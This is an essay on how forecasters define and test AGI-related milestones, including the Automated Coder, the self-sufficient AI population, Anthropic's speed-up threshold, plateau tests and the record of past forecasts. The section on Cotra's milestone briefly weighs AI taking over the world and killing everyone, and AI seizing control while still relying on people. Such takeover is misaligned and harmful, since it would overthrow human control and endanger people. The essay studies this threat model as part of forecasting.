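Suppose that in 2035 a cheap AI reaches the 95th percentile on every task in every such occupation except court interpreting, where it reaches that level on only 85% of tasks. One panellist votes no because the criteria contain the word "every". Another agrees about what the AI can do but votes yes, because one small profession seems a poor reason to deny that AGI exists. Anyone forecasting the result therefore has to predict how panellists will read the criteria, as well as what AI will be able to do.

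A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI beats "the top human performance on the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The imagined AI of 2035 clearly does not meet that description, because at the 95th percentile it still performs worse than the best people in every job.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question with more concrete tests. According to the copy of its criteria on Longterm Wiki, the AI must have general robotic abilities and pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. A single pass is enough if the site's administrators consider the test well designed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that these criteria are both too strict and too lax. They could remain unmet long after AI can do remote jobs, because robots are still clumsy. But an AI that met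 them all might still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the criteria tests long projects.

Forecasters can avoid disputes over criteria by letting a vote or a named judge decide the outcome. One question in a 2022 forecasting tournament depends on whether Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The prediction market Manifold has used monthly polls of its users that leave AGI undefined. When one such market opened, a third of respondents already thought a weak form of AGI existed. These questions always get an answer, but the answer can change with opinion even if the technology stays the same.

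Forecasts of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depend on how both terms are defined. On a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), forecasters in October 2025 expected 32.8 months between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence, with a range from 9 months to 11 years. If Metaculus declared weak AGI a year early on a technicality, the measured gap would grow by a year without any change in AI.

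### Replacing coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will be able to replace particular workers. It has since replaced the scenario's "superhuman coder" with the "Automated Coder". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. Similarly, a company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

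These definitions avoid the word "intelligence", but they depend on a choice that no company has to make. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of work a month with AI and 10 without it, while AI alone produces 30. If the company had to choose between the engineers and the AI, it would keep the AI, so the AI counts as an Automated Coder. But firing the engineers would cut output by 70%, so the company keeps both, and outsiders see no change.

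Measurements of agents don't show when the milestone arrives either. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. By August the group was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. A direct trial would be more convincing. A company could give the same research problem and computing budget to a team of AI agents and a team of people without AI, and have outside judges compare the results.

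In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. The group used several forecasting methods and calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

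| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

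The methods' agreement is less impressive than the table suggests, because several rely on information from Anthropic and all assume that a recent trend will continue. The last method's February date also comes from a small and unusual share of the model's runs, since even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

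In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research bears on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but doesn't show that such a researcher could soon build an AI that beats experts at everything. Building such an AI may require data from fields outside AI, which takes time to collect. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive when forecast without settling the disagreement about superintelligence. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of Anthropic's acceleration.

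### An AI population that needs no people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra suggested a very different milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". It would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to house them. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

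Self-sufficiency remains a fairly clear milestone even if an AI's abilities are uneven. An AI that could do everything except replace a failed electrical transformer would eventually lose power. Self-sufficiency would also be difficult to fake, since outsiders can see whether mines and chip factories still employ people. Nobody can run the full test, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and no one knows whether the AIs could manage without them. Smaller trials, such as leaving robots to run one power station for a year, could reduce the uncertainty.

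Reaching the milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. If companies kept humans in charge of power plants, a very capable AI might not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that substantively disagrees with her about what will happen.

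She chose the milestone because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But she accepts that AI might seize control while still relying on people for physical work, so a warning based on self-sufficiency could come too late. Self-sufficiency also has little to do with the benefits people hope for, since an AI could cure most diseases while depending on human electricians.

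### Twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous abilities in its models, includes a threshold based on the speed of progress. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thinks METR's study shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

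The speed of AI progress is easier to quantify than superintelligence, and forecasters have some practice predicting it. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.

The result still depends heavily on the baseline. METR's ratio of 1.9 uses a baseline rise of 15 points a year in Anthropic's index. If someone found an earlier stretch with a sustained rise of 20 points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.45. Anthropic owns the index and has the most informative evidence about causes, but it may want to cross the threshold late if crossing brings new duties, or early if that impresses investors.

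The speed of progress is also a poor guide to how capable AI is. A company could double the pace while its AI is only modestly capable, mainly on checkable tasks. If AI reached superintelligence at the old steady pace, it would never meet this threshold.

### A scale with ten axes

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* is inspired by an astronomer's ranking of civilisations by energy use. Its levels run from fixed automation at 0 to AGI at 4, with superintelligence at 5. To reach level 5, an AI must beat experts by a statistically reliable margin in every family of tasks tested.

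The scale scores an agent from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use and control of a physical body, and combines them in a geometric mean. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.01 on the physical one gets only 0.57 overall.

Several rules make cheating harder. Testers fix the agent's budget, change the layout of websites and software during the test, and keep records so that others can repeat it. They also compare an agent that has modified itself with a frozen copy. If the modified agent's score rises from 60 to 70 while the frozen copy's rises from 60 to 64, perhaps because the new test questions were easier, the modified agent gets credit for only 6 points.

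The scale also measures self-improvement by dividing an agent's gain in ability by the resources the agent itself decided to use. A theorem in the paper shows that a level-3 agent will eventually reach level 5 if it improves fast enough, but not that any real agent will do so. The published examples use synthetic data, so the scale still lacks a track record. Its main weakness as a substitute for the word "superintelligence" is that somebody must choose the families of tasks, a problem the word also has.

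### The milestones compared

| Milestone | Can outsiders observe it? | Can someone game it? | Does it survive jaggedness? | Does it track fears and hopes? | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Only through a trial, or if a company replaces its engineers | Yes, a company can claim or deny it | Mostly, because it covers one job | Partly, as a step towards faster AI research | Open, because no company has had to choose |
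| Superhuman AI researcher | Same problem | Yes, in the same way | Mostly, but it may not lead to ability elsewhere | Closely, for people who fear runaway improvement | No, and the AI Futures Project expects it in 2027 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Yes at the extremes, with a long unclear period between | Hard to fake | Yes, one missing skill prevents it | Closely for extinction, hardly at all for hopes | No, people still run the mines, factories and grid |
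| Anthropic's threshold | Barely, since most key evidence is secret | Yes, through the index or the baseline | Poorly, because the index favours checkable work | Partly, as an early warning | Disputed, with METR's estimate at about 2 and its interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Level 5 of the Kardashev-style scale | Yes, if testers publish everything | Less easily, though the choice of tasks matters | Yes, the AI must win in every family | Depends on the tasks | No, if the tasks include paid freelance projects, where agents still usually fall short |

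No milestone does well in every column. Self-sufficiency is the hardest to dispute after the fact, but it may arrive years after the events people want to be warned about. Anthropic's threshold gives early warning but is the easiest to dispute. Forecasting several milestones separately is more informative than choosing one, because people who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about how far apart the milestones are. Tadepalli, for example, could accept the project's date for a superhuman AI researcher and still reject its date for an AI that surpasses experts at everything.

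### Checking for a plateau

Testing for a plateau in AI progress requires a measure and a period, but no definition of intelligence. Flat scores alone don't confirm a plateau, because scores can also stop rising when models are already near the maximum, when companies stop publishing results, or when a government stops large training runs. The measure must therefore leave room for improvement, and the period must be long enough to cover several new models.

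| Measure | Can outsiders observe it? | Can someone game it? | Does it survive jaggedness? | Does it track fears and hopes? | Plateau by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Yes, while METR can make longer tasks | Partly, by training on similar tasks | Poorly, since it covers mostly software | Loosely | No, it doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Partly, in the same way | Poorly, because gains in one field can hide a halt in another | Loosely | No |
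| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Less easily, since people judge the work | Better, since it covers several kinds of work | Closely for jobs | No, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year |
| Companies' own completion rates | Only what they publish | Yes, staff choose which tasks to delegate | Well, if companies report each kind of work separately | Closely for AI research | No at 50% reliability, arguable at 80% |

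The last row shows why it matters to agree on a measure beforehand. OpenAI's internal horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months at 50% reliability but only 1.3-fold at 80%, and at that rate it would take about a year and a half to double. Someone who chose the measure after seeing both results could report either rapid growth or something close to a plateau. Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which would at least let outsiders choose a measure in advance for both companies.

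### Two forecasts that could fail

A forecast of continued growth might read: "By 31 December 2027, METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours for some AI model."

The best models now have a horizon of about 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 530 hours by that date. If the doubling time lengthens to a year, it will reach only 87. A threshold of 200 hours is fair because METR's measurements have often been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Half of 530 is still above 200 and twice 87 is still below it, so an ordinary measuring error wouldn't make the wrong side win. If METR reports that its tasks are too short to tell, neither side wins.

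Someone who expects a plateau might forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2028 will be less than 8 points above the best score on 31 December 2026.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 149, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about 17 months later, which is a rise of 12 points a year. Two more years at that pace would add 24 points, and people who expect growth need only a third of that increase to win. The forecast allows for some rise because a record can go up by luck alone. If 20 equally able models had random errors of about 2 points each, the highest score would be nearly 4 points above their true ability. Epoch would have to calculate both scores with the same version of the index, and the benchmarks would need enough hard questions to measure further gains.

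Both forecasts also need a rule about deliberate slowdowns. A simple rule would cancel them if a law or an agreement between companies stopped the largest training runs for more than six months. Without it, someone who doubted the technology could appear to be right only because a ban had slowed progress.

Both forecasts could come true, since the horizon could pass 200 hours in 2027 and the index could stall in 2028. Each person should therefore give a probability for each. Suppose an optimist gives the first an 85% chance and a sceptic gives it 35%. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the horizon passes 200 hours, the optimist's penalty is 0.02 and the sceptic's is 0.42. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.72 and 0.12. Under this rule, people get the lowest penalty on average by stating the probability they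 believe.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In the 2022 tournament that included the Bostrom question, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. On four AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

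Across all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the program either. Many questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a program, so this result doesn't prove that AI trends will continue.

Later forecasts were often too low as well. Soon after one LEAP survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert had predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In a spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, an early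 version of Claude Mythos had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026. He himself had forecast a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

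A group with a particular interest in AI did better over one year. Epoch AI compared 421 people's predictions for 2025 with the results. Half of these people expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
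| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were fairly good at benchmarks and much worse at AI's effects on the world, though not always in the same direction.

*AI 2027* made more ambitious predictions, and its authors have checked some of them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months instead of the predicted two. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared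 with the predicted 13.

An average over such different things can mislead. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was at only 17% of the predicted level by the scenario authors' own estimate, and that benchmarks and data centres did most to raise the average. One of the authors replied that revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change within a year may reflect a real surge, but it also shows how uncertain these estimates are. The November figure relies on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

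Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027* (2025), have also moved their dates in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median back to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but dates that shift by years within months deserve wide error bars. A 2027 without AGI would not by itself refute the group's forecast, because 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median dates were somewhat later, according to a note they later added to *AI 2027*.

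AI models can now make such forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best models about as accurate as superforecasters, though not clearly better. These models could make it easy to produce far more forecasts, but the forecasts would be subject to the same disputes over what counts as AGI.

Short-term accuracy has so far been little help in deciding whose long-term forecast to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risks over the rest of the century. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Both groups predicted similar scores for the coming year but disagreed about what those results would lead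 to.
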